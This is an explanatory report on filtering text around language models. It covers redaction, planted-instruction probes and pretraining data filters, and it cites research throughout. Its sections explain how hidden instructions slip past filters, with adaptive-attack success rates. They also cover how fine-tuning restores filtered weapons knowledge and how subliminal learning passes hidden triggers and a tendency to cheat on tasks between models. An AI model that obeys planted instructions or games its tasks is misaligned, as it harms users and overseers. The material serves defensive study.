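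In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The reader has time to open the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster can't open it, and can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The filter must therefore treat the two alike, and blocking both would make it useless.

The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. It also requires that innocent prompts be varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter run significantly faster than the reader and have no access to the reader's internal workings. The theorem still holds even if the filter's makers tested the reader with as many prompts as they liked. If the attacker and the reader share a secret key, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough, and even a filter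 with more computing power than the reader fails.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that edit a prompt instead of blocking it, as most privacy filters do. This part of the proof relies on watermarks, hidden patterns in the wording of a text. If a watermark can survive the filter's edits, so can a hidden instruction. A watermark might well survive a small edit such as replacing a few names. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that destroys the instruction by rewriting the whole text, but heavy rewriting also reduces utility.

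The reader in the proof is artificial. It has a special mode for finding and opening puzzles, and the theorem does not show that any model in use has one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't show how often they lead to real attacks.

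Ball and colleagues have a better argument in the 2026 version. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the models needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This matters to a regulator, but less to a company that puts a filter in front of one model and can test the two together.

The theorem doesn't give a miss rate for everyday filters. It also doesn't apply to accidental misses, such as an overlooked patient's name, because it relies on someone deliberately hiding text in a time-lock puzzle. Nor does it show that a filter with more computing power, or with access to the reader's internal workings, would succeed.

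### How often planted instructions get through

Security researchers call planted instructions prompt injection. Anthropic uses filters called probes to inspect the web pages, files and other material a model's tools return before the model acts on them. It reports how often attacks succeed with and without the probes, which gives a rough idea of how many attacks the probes stop.

The hardest test used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that it was then tested on, and it made 200 attempts at each. These are the results for the newer of two versions of Shade, with the models allowed to reason before acting:

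| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% → 15.8% | 36 → 35 of 40 |

The probes cut successful attempts by 77% for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Opus 5, but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. An attacker with 200 attempts still broke nearly every scenario, so even a filter that stops four out of five attacks hardly delays someone who can keep trying, though it is valuable against someone who tries once.

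An older version of Shade did much worse. With probes on, 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, 200 attempts at each would be expected to break about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade broke only 18, and about 4.6% of its attempts on those succeeded. This calculation therefore overestimated how many scenarios Shade would break, but an attacker who can choose the target would choose one of the 18.

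The results for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate filter for cybersecurity misuse sent it about 64% of the requests in the harder test. All the successful attacks were on the older model's responses, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but the filter seems to have made a different kind of attack easier by sending requests to the older model.

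Anthropic says it deliberately made the conditions favourable to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. The success rates are therefore much higher than an ordinary malicious web page would probably achieve.

Tests with fixed attacks give far lower success rates. Gray Swan also has a collection of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. Without any probes, an attacker using this collection against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts against other companies' models, the attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most robust model and between 24% and 53% against most models.

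But Anthropic itself warns that a low success rate on fixed attacks can be misleading. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, yet the newer Shade succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios against the same model with probes on. Browsing and coding are different tasks, so the contrast isn't entirely due to the attacker's ability to adapt. How an instruction arrives also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly in the chat.

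Anthropic does not report how often the probes flag harmless text, and this matters because planted instructions are rare. Suppose that 100 documents in a million contain one, and that a probe catches 80 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless documents, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, or 125 for each attack it catches. To raise roughly one false alarm per attack caught, it could flag only about 0.01% of harmless documents.

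### What defenders can do

The easiest defence is to normalise the text, which means converting it to a standard form before the filter reads it. An ordinary program can tidy up spacing, line breaks and many substituted symbols. If the reader also receives the tidied version, it and the filter work from the same characters. Normalising could damage program code or tables, where spacing carries meaning. It also does nothing about a misleading label, which uses normal characters.

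Retraining can deal with disturbances that have no mechanical fix. It improved Privacy Filter's recall on the medical and legal questions in SPY, but those came from a fixed set. A hostile author can look for another weakness once the filter is retrained, so defenders need a steady supply of new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to produce them so that the company can find and fix weaknesses in its other models before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

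A larger filter would narrow the gap in understanding, but Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as capable as the reader could do the task itself, making the reader unnecessary. It would also be unclear why the filter should be trusted, since a filter that understands planted instructions well enough to recognise every disguise may also be capable of obeying them.

The remaining option is to give a small filter access to the reader's internal signals, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The reader has already decoded the disguised instruction, so the filter only has to recognise the result. The theorem doesn't apply to filters of this kind, but that doesn't prove they work. They can stop a model from acting on a planted instruction, because there is time to intervene between reading and acting. A hospital can't use one to keep names from an outside company's model, because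 the model would have to read the names first.

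## Filtering the text a stronger model is trained on

A filter can also work much earlier, on the text a model learns from. Developers train language models on hundreds of millions of documents, mostly web pages, and many developers screen them first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from a new model's training text. Other filters are meant to keep a model from learning about biological or chemical weapons.

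Mistakes are harder to correct here. If a filter in front of a finished model misses a password, the operator can fix the filter before the next request. If a training filter misses a document, the model may draw on it in any later conversation, and improving the filter won't remove what the model has learned. Developers can try to suppress knowledge after training, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred further training steps, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods. (In each step, the model adjusts its parameters to fit one batch of text.)

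### A word list and a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove a kind of biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Their filter has two stages:

1. An ordinary program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. The researchers compared those papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in. This clears about 92% of documents.
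2. ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with 395 million parameters, reads the rest. The filter removes a document if the classifier gives any part of it a score above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight suspicion is enough.

Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. The string searches need no graphics processors, and the classifier reads only the documents they flag. The classifier is also about a seventeenth the size of the model in training, and it only has to label the text, not learn from it. The difference in processor time is smaller. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, compared with about five days on 128 for training, which is nearly a fifth as many processor-hours, though several models can share one filtered dataset.

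On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the word list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. With web pages added, recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%. The second recall figure is weak evidence of how well the list finds relevant web pages, because the researchers took the added pages from those the list had already flagged. All of the roughly 1,000 relevant pages among them therefore counted as found, which alone accounts for the rise in recall. Nobody measured how often the list misses a page that explains the same biology in everyday words.

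### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of weapons-related biology questions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes all four answers. In the other, the model rates each answer without the other three in the prompt. Guessing scores 25% on both. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests.

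| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated answers separately. Their multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, but this doesn't necessarily show knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some of the remaining questions may contain similar clues. The differences in general ability are small and could be due to chance.

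O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still performed worse on that subject than the unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't supply the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival method, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful topics.

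O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. This resembles the attacks on masked court judgments, where access to the right document mattered more than the model's ability. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given the abstract. A model with web search can therefore look up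 what was filtered from its training data, though its user could search for the same pages without it.

### Other results, and a misleading test score

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on its own models, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing scores 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third.

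The team had first compared several classifiers on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, given written instructions, did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second stage after the small model. The two-stage filter was worse than the small model alone, and a model trained on the text it let through did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used to compare the classifiers.

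Document filters can also be too coarse, because they have to keep or remove a whole article on farming even if only two of its sentences are about treating a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The document classifier had the higher F1 (0.941 against 0.894 for the token classifier), but the two scores measure different things and don't show which filter leaves less medical text behind.

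Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. It is less clear how much further training the effect survives. *DETER* (2026) also used medicine, with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, training a filtered model on 100,000 tokens of medical articles was enough for it to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Combining filtering with training against medical text raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the original training. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap, because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it can answer specific questions about them.

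Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

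### A fact that no document states

Removing every statement of a fact from the training text may still leave enough hints for a model to work it out. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training documents included that fact.

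One distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, narrows this to at most two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The researchers made this harder by adding errors to the distances and using only cities at least 2,000 km away. After about 5,000 examples for each of five unknown cities, the model could often answer questions such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. It did this by combining the distances with what it already knew about geography, without writing out any reasoning.

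The model also learned how biased a coin was from single tosses, and the rule behind a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. It was unreliable and failed to learn some functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, so stronger models may need fewer hints, although both models are now old.

No document here names Paris as City 50337, so a filter that removed every such document would have perfect recall without removing anything. The hints identify the city in combination, as an age, town and job can identify a patient, but they are spread over thousands of documents. To block the inference, the filter would have to judge what the whole collection implies to a model that already knows geography. The inference is harder to make from real training text, which rarely contains thousands of statements about one hidden fact, all with the same label.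 The experiment doesn't show how often models make such inferences from ordinary web pages.

### A trait that no document mentions

In Treutlein's experiment, a person with an atlas could find the answer in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

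1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining numbers. It never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before when their teacher model preferred owls. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks can also pass, though the effect depended heavily on the exact set-up.

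In Cloud's main experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. A toy model with two adjustable parameters, a and b, illustrates why this matters. Suppose its answer on the number task is a + b and its preference for owls is b. Both parameters start at 1, so teacher and student each answer 2. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 2, which changes its answer to 3. The student is then trained to answer 3. Standard training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the answer, so the student's a and b both rise to 1.5. Its preference for owls has increased by half, although it was trained only on the number task. If the student's preference had depended on a third parameter instead, the same training would have left that preference unchanged.

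Cloud makes a similar theoretical argument for real models. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's output moves it toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied how much the two models had in common, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that had a stronger preference than every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

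| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

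Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model through filtered numbers. So for text data, the main risk is training a model on the output of a closely related model, which is common when developers use one version of a model to produce training text for the next.

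The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training changed all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it depended on the instructions placed before each question. One student model chose wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, but 12.9% of the time without any instructions. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they changed every parameter, though in a much smaller model.

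### Why better filtering does not remove it

Gisler and colleagues tested a much stricter filter on ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased statements about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. One language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the filter discarded any that scored 0.95 or below out of 1 or contained a word linked to the animal. A second model rejected about 2% of what remained. Students trained on these paraphrases still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles, but small or not statistically clear for three other animals.

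The teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. The filter again kept only faithful versions, yet the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. The filter made very few mistakes by its own test, because the paraphrases kept the intended meaning. But it checked only meaning, while the student also learned from the choice of words.

The signal may be spread across many documents rather than contained in any one. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random lists passed on 40 to 92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that reads one list at a time can't detect that some numbers are slightly too common across 10,000 lists.

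Other remedies change the training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained student models on a biased teacher's solutions to maths problems. Paraphrasing the problems often failed to stop the bias from transferring. Penalising the student for drifting from its original behaviour, most heavily at the start, worked better. Averaged over five models, the penalty cut the rise in the unwanted preference from 3.3 points to 0.9 and hardly changed the gain in maths accuracy (22.2 points against 23.0). However, one of the five, Llama-3-8B, lost 7.3 points of its accuracy gain.

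A filter can also help if it looks at something other than meaning. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when the student skipped the tokens where it and the teacher would have made different predictions. This filter requires access to both models. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training text and testing that model for unwanted traits, which would not depend on finding any trace in the text.

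Subliminal learning works by changing the student's parameters, so it gives no reason to expect a finished model to pick up a trait just by reading filtered text in a prompt.

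## What a filter is worth as one layer among several

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of the details they should remove. If their misses are independent, a detail gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. This multiplication is the usual argument for layered defences, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

The multiplication is wrong if the same details are hard for both filters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and c the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same details. The share that gets past both is then:

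p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both filters miss 5% of attacks, the square-root term is 0.0475. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.0238, or about 2.6%. Adding the second filter roughly halves the misses, whereas it would cut them by a factor of 20 if the two filters' misses were independent.

### Why language models fail together

Developers train models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models tend to share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design.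 More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had no obvious connection.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so the right answer was outvoted on about 14% of them.

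Two 2026 studies measured the correlation that the formula needs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The last column applies their correlations to two filters that each miss 5%:

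| Models compared | Correlation of errors | Details past both filters |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 0 | 0.25% |
| A leading commercial model and a small open one (Hossain) | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain) | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain) | 0.56 | 2.9% |

Each extra layer helps less than the one before. Kohli's nine models were each wrong about a third of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on about one item in 25,000, but they were all wrong on 51 of 1,000. People's errors seem to be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, and between the errors of three companies' models at 0.74 to 0.82.

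None of these tasks was redaction, but the Texas Children's Hospital study provides a rough check. Palacios and colleagues compared the misses of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Kimi two models at a time. Of the items that at least one model in a pair missed, both missed 30 to 43%. If the two models miss about equally often, this overlap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 between their misses. A reasonable guess is therefore 0.5 for two large models that read the same note with the same instructions.

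The second row of the table suggests that unlike models make better pairs. In Hossain's test, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small open ones 34%. By the formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 4.8% of items. Two leading models from different companies, with a correlation of 0.42, would both be wrong on 5.3%. The small model is much weaker but slightly more useful as a partner, because its errors are less correlated with the leading model's.

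But low correlation is easy to get. A layer that flagged texts by tossing a coin would be independent of every other filter and would catch half of the harmful texts that any of them missed, while also flagging half of all harmless texts.

### What second layers added in practice

Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with more than one model call, and none had a higher F1 than a single pass by Sonnet with detailed instructions. They scored these on the ten notes that an expert had marked again:

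| Arrangement | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass by Sonnet | 98.1% | 84.4% | 0.907 |
| Majority vote of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Kimi | 98.6% | 83.2% | 0.902 |
| Majority vote of three runs of one two-model pipeline | 95.9% | 84.6% | 0.899 |

In that two-model pipeline, Sonnet removed everything suspicious and Opus restored what it judged harmless. The pipeline's F1 varied from 0.890 to 0.942 over five runs, and four of the five scored below the single pass. Voting among three runs didn't help, because all three made the same needless removals. In another arrangement, a second pass searched for anything the first had missed and made only 20 more replacements. The first pass had already caught 222 of the 227 items the expert had added.

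The paper's explanation is that a second pass over the same note has no information that the first one lacked. This fits the results, but a small gain doesn't show up in F1. The vote among three different models missed about 25 of 1,758 items, compared with about 33 for the single pass, but it made about 30 more needless removals and took three calls per note instead of one. A hospital that cares mostly about misses might accept that. The single pass also left few misses to fix, because its instructions were based on errors in the same hospital's notes.

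Layers of different kinds did better in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*. On 844 identifying details in nursing notes, a language model running on a single workstation missed 4.4%, and a token classifier trained on other hospital notes missed 13.0%. Together they missed 1.3%, or about 11 details. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about five, so the correlation between their misses was only about 0.1. The language model was bad at detecting places, but the classifier was good at it and found 19 of the 23 places the language model had missed.

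On the notes held back for the final test, adding the classifier cut the misses from about 31 to 10 of 889 details, but precision fell from 83.2% to 54.3%. The classifier added roughly 27 needless removals for each extra detail it caught.

Other layers in the same study added almost nothing to the language model's recall. Lists of names and places raised it from 96.3% to 96.7% but lowered precision by 20 points. Patterns found a quarter of the details when they ran alone but made no measurable difference to recall when added to the language model, so how well a layer does alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to another.

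The study also used the language model as a reviewer that could cancel removals. When it reviewed its own removals, recall fell by 24.6 points and precision rose by only 3.3. When it reviewed the classifier's removals, and could not cancel those of places or organisations, it wrongly restored two details and raised precision by 11.9 points. A reviewer can still leave many false alarms in place. In *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026), combining several runs with a reviewer raised the number of identifying codes found from 13 to 15 of 20, but also raised false alarms from 10 to 13.

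Hu and colleagues provide the clearest case for adding a different kind of layer. Their string search caught what their model-based system had left in 159 of 160 texts, and it takes almost no compute. The search fails when a detail is misspelt or missing from its list, while the model-based system failed for largely unrelated reasons.

### When the second layer is an outside model

A stronger checker would often catch more, but it usually runs on another company's computers, so using it discloses the text to that company. Suppose 50 of 1,000 filtered texts still contain a name, and an outside checker catches 45 of them. The company that runs the reader then receives five names instead of 50, but the company that runs the checker has received all 50.

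If one company runs both the checker and the stronger model, it has seen 50 names with or without the check. The organisation can still stop the 45 texts from going any further, which has some value if the company deletes the texts it checks but keeps those it processes. A contract can require the deletion, as the one at Texas Children's Hospital did. Hu and colleagues also mention running the checker inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's operator can't read.

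Another option is to use the strong model only on invented texts, to estimate how much the local layers miss. This discloses no real data, but Hu and colleagues found that an estimate made on unfiltered texts may not hold for filtered ones.

When a filter is there to protect the model that reads the text, using an outside model as the filter usually doesn't expose secrets. An outside model can freely check a public web page for planted instructions because the page holds nothing secret, but checking a customer's private email would expose its contents to that model.

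### False alarms at a million documents a day

Every layer that can hold a document back also creates work. Suppose an organisation filters a million documents a day, 1,000 of them still contain a name afterwards, and a checker catches 900 of those. People review every document the checker flags, and each reviewer spends two minutes on a document and works six hours a day.

| Clean documents flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
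|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% | 283 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 61 |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 6 |

A checker that wrongly flags only one clean document in a hundred needs 61 full-time reviewers, who find nothing in 11 of every 12 documents they open. They will be under pressure to hurry, and people miss things even when they aren't rushed. The clinicians in the 2008 experiment found between 63% and 94% of identifiers. At those rates, the reviewers would let through 54 to 333 of the 900 documents the checker correctly flagged, on top of the 100 it missed.

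If the organisation adds a second checker and holds a document when either one flags it, fewer leaks get through, but the false alarm rates nearly add up. Two checkers that each wrongly flag 1% of clean documents would together flag up to 2%. If it holds a document only when both flag it, there are fewer false alarms but more missed leaks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of leaks would then miss up to 20%.

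Benchmarks can hide the load of false alarms because they are full of personal details, while most ordinary traffic isn't. Hsu and Berlin therefore set each detector's threshold so that it raised few false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then compared recall. They intend their small detector to scan all traffic first, with slower methods examining only what it flags. This saves a great deal of computation, but the slower methods can't catch anything the first scan misses.

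The system built by Hu and colleagues is far from able to handle such volumes. In its main run, it sent 250 of 400 texts to human review. It took an average of 203 seconds per text on a desktop computer. At these rates, a million texts a day would require about 2,350 such computers running around the clock and nearly 3,500 reviewers.

### Sending a rewritten question

Some designs rely less on finding every detail because they send less text. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model writes a new question for the outside model. The outside model answers it, and the local model combines the answer with the user's original message to write the reply. When one user wanted an email applying for a job at a named company in a named city, the outside model received a request for a formal email to the human resources department of "a company".

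The team tested this on 237 real messages to ChatGPT, which contained an average of three private details each. They used a judge model to check whether each reply was at least as good as ChatGPT's original reply.

| Arrangement | Replies at least as good | Private details sent out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full message | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON (Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
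| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the details deleted | 77.2% | 0% |

Rewriting clearly beat deletion on quality. But the local model alone came within four points of rewriting without sending anything out, and with 237 messages that gap could be due to chance. The judge also agreed with human raters only 65 to 71% of the time. All these models date from 2024, and the case for asking an outside model is stronger when the local one can't do the task.

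At a leakage rate of 7.5% per detail, about one in five messages containing three details would expose at least one, assuming the leaks are independent.

The bill for the outside model rose by about a fifth because the replies were longer. The organisation also needs hardware for the local model. Some rewritten questions no longer asked for what the user wanted. For example, a request to rewrite an email became a question about cheap ways to travel.

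The leakage figure depends heavily on the local model and its instructions. In the original study, it ranged from 7.5% to 39.3% after the team tuned the instructions for each model. *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, tuned them again using a score that rewarded good replies and a high estimate of how many people fit the question. On the same 237 messages, leakage ranged from 11% to 67%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had leaked 7.5%, now leaked 35.8%, because the new score did not directly penalise leaks. The estimate of how many people fit barely changed, so an operator who watched only that number would have missed the increase in leakage.

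### Keeping requests local, and sending only permitted fields

An organisation can also answer sensitive requests locally and send out only the rest. The sensitive requests then get the weaker model's answers, even though they may be the ones where a good answer matters most. This design still depends on detection, but the detector only has to decide whether each request is sensitive, instead of finding every sensitive detail in it.

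The decision to keep a request local or send it out can itself reveal something. If a clinic's system keeps every question about HIV local, an observer who sees a request stay local learns something about the patient. Gaikwad (2025), in *AVEC*, proves that no fixed rule of this kind can satisfy differential privacy, and proposes making the choice partly random. With ε = ln 3, the system would reverse a quarter of its choices, so it would send out some requests that the rule would have kept local. In Gaikwad's simulation, which used no real language models, about a third of requests stayed local.

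A stricter design passes on only fields that the organisation has approved in advance. For the heart patient who wants to start jogging, a form might allow the patient's age by decade (eight options), the type of operation (40) and the months since the operation (12). The program builds the question from these choices and discards everything else, so a name in the original message cannot reach the stronger model.

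Such a form still reveals something, but the organisation can calculate the most it can reveal, which it can't do with free text. There are 8 × 40 × 12 = 3,840 possible combinations, or 11.9 bits. In a town of 120,000 people, an average of 31 would share each combination if they were spread evenly. In practice the spread will be uneven, and a rare operation could still single someone out.

The form also leaves out anything its designer didn't foresee. If the patient also has a bad knee, the advice won't reflect that. Adding a box for "other information" would fix this but bring back the original problem.

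Fixed fields also protect against planted instructions. A field that accepts only a date or one of ten job titles can't contain the sentence "forward this to the accounts department", but the stronger model may still act on a false date.

### Limiting what the reader can do

An organisation can reduce the harm each miss causes instead of trying to catch more. In Wen and Li's tests, attackers without web search named far fewer people than attackers with it. Removing web search also stops the reader from looking things up for legitimate tasks, and it works only where the organisation controls the reader. An outside company that keeps the text can search the web with it later.

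For planted instructions, limiting what the model can do matters more than filtering what it reads. A model that can read email but not send it can't forward anything, however many instructions get past the filter. If it has to send email, a person can approve each message. Suppose the model reads 10,000 emails a day, nearly all harmless, and drafts 200. A person would have to check 200 drafts, while a filter that flags 1% of harmless emails would raise about 100 false alarms and still miss some attacks. Approval takes more of people's time here, but the reviewer only has to notice that a draft is wrong, not recognise the attack behind it.

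### What a designer may credit to a weak filter

A designer can count on a weak filter for the reduction in accidental exposure measured on the kind of text it will handle, which is usually best counted in documents. If an audit of 1,000 letters finds a patient's name in 900 before filtering and in 30 after, the filter has cut accidental exposure of names by about 97% on such letters. That result is not evidence that the filter works as well on letters from another department, or that it stops a reader from working out who the patient is.

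A small audit can't show that a filter's leak rate is very low. If people check n filtered documents and find no leaks, the true share of documents that leak could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean documents, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Checkers also miss some leaks, so these limits are somewhat optimistic.

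When there are several layers, each should get credit only for what it catches that the others miss. The simplest way to measure this is to run all the layers on the same documents and count what gets past every one. Counting each kind of detail separately is safer, because the layers' misses can have a low average correlation even when every layer misses one kind, such as a hospital's abbreviation, and for that kind several layers protect no better than one.

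A layer also provides no protection while it is broken. If a detector crashes and the system treats the missing output as "nothing found", every document passes that layer. The layered program for nursing notes avoids this by returning no text if any of its detectors fails. This causes some interruptions, but it means the measured miss rate applies to every document the program releases.

High recall on ordinary documents is no reason to rely on a filter against an author who wants text to get through, since such an author can keep trying until something works. A test with an attacker that adapts to the filter can justify some reliance, but only against attackers of about that strength making that many attempts.

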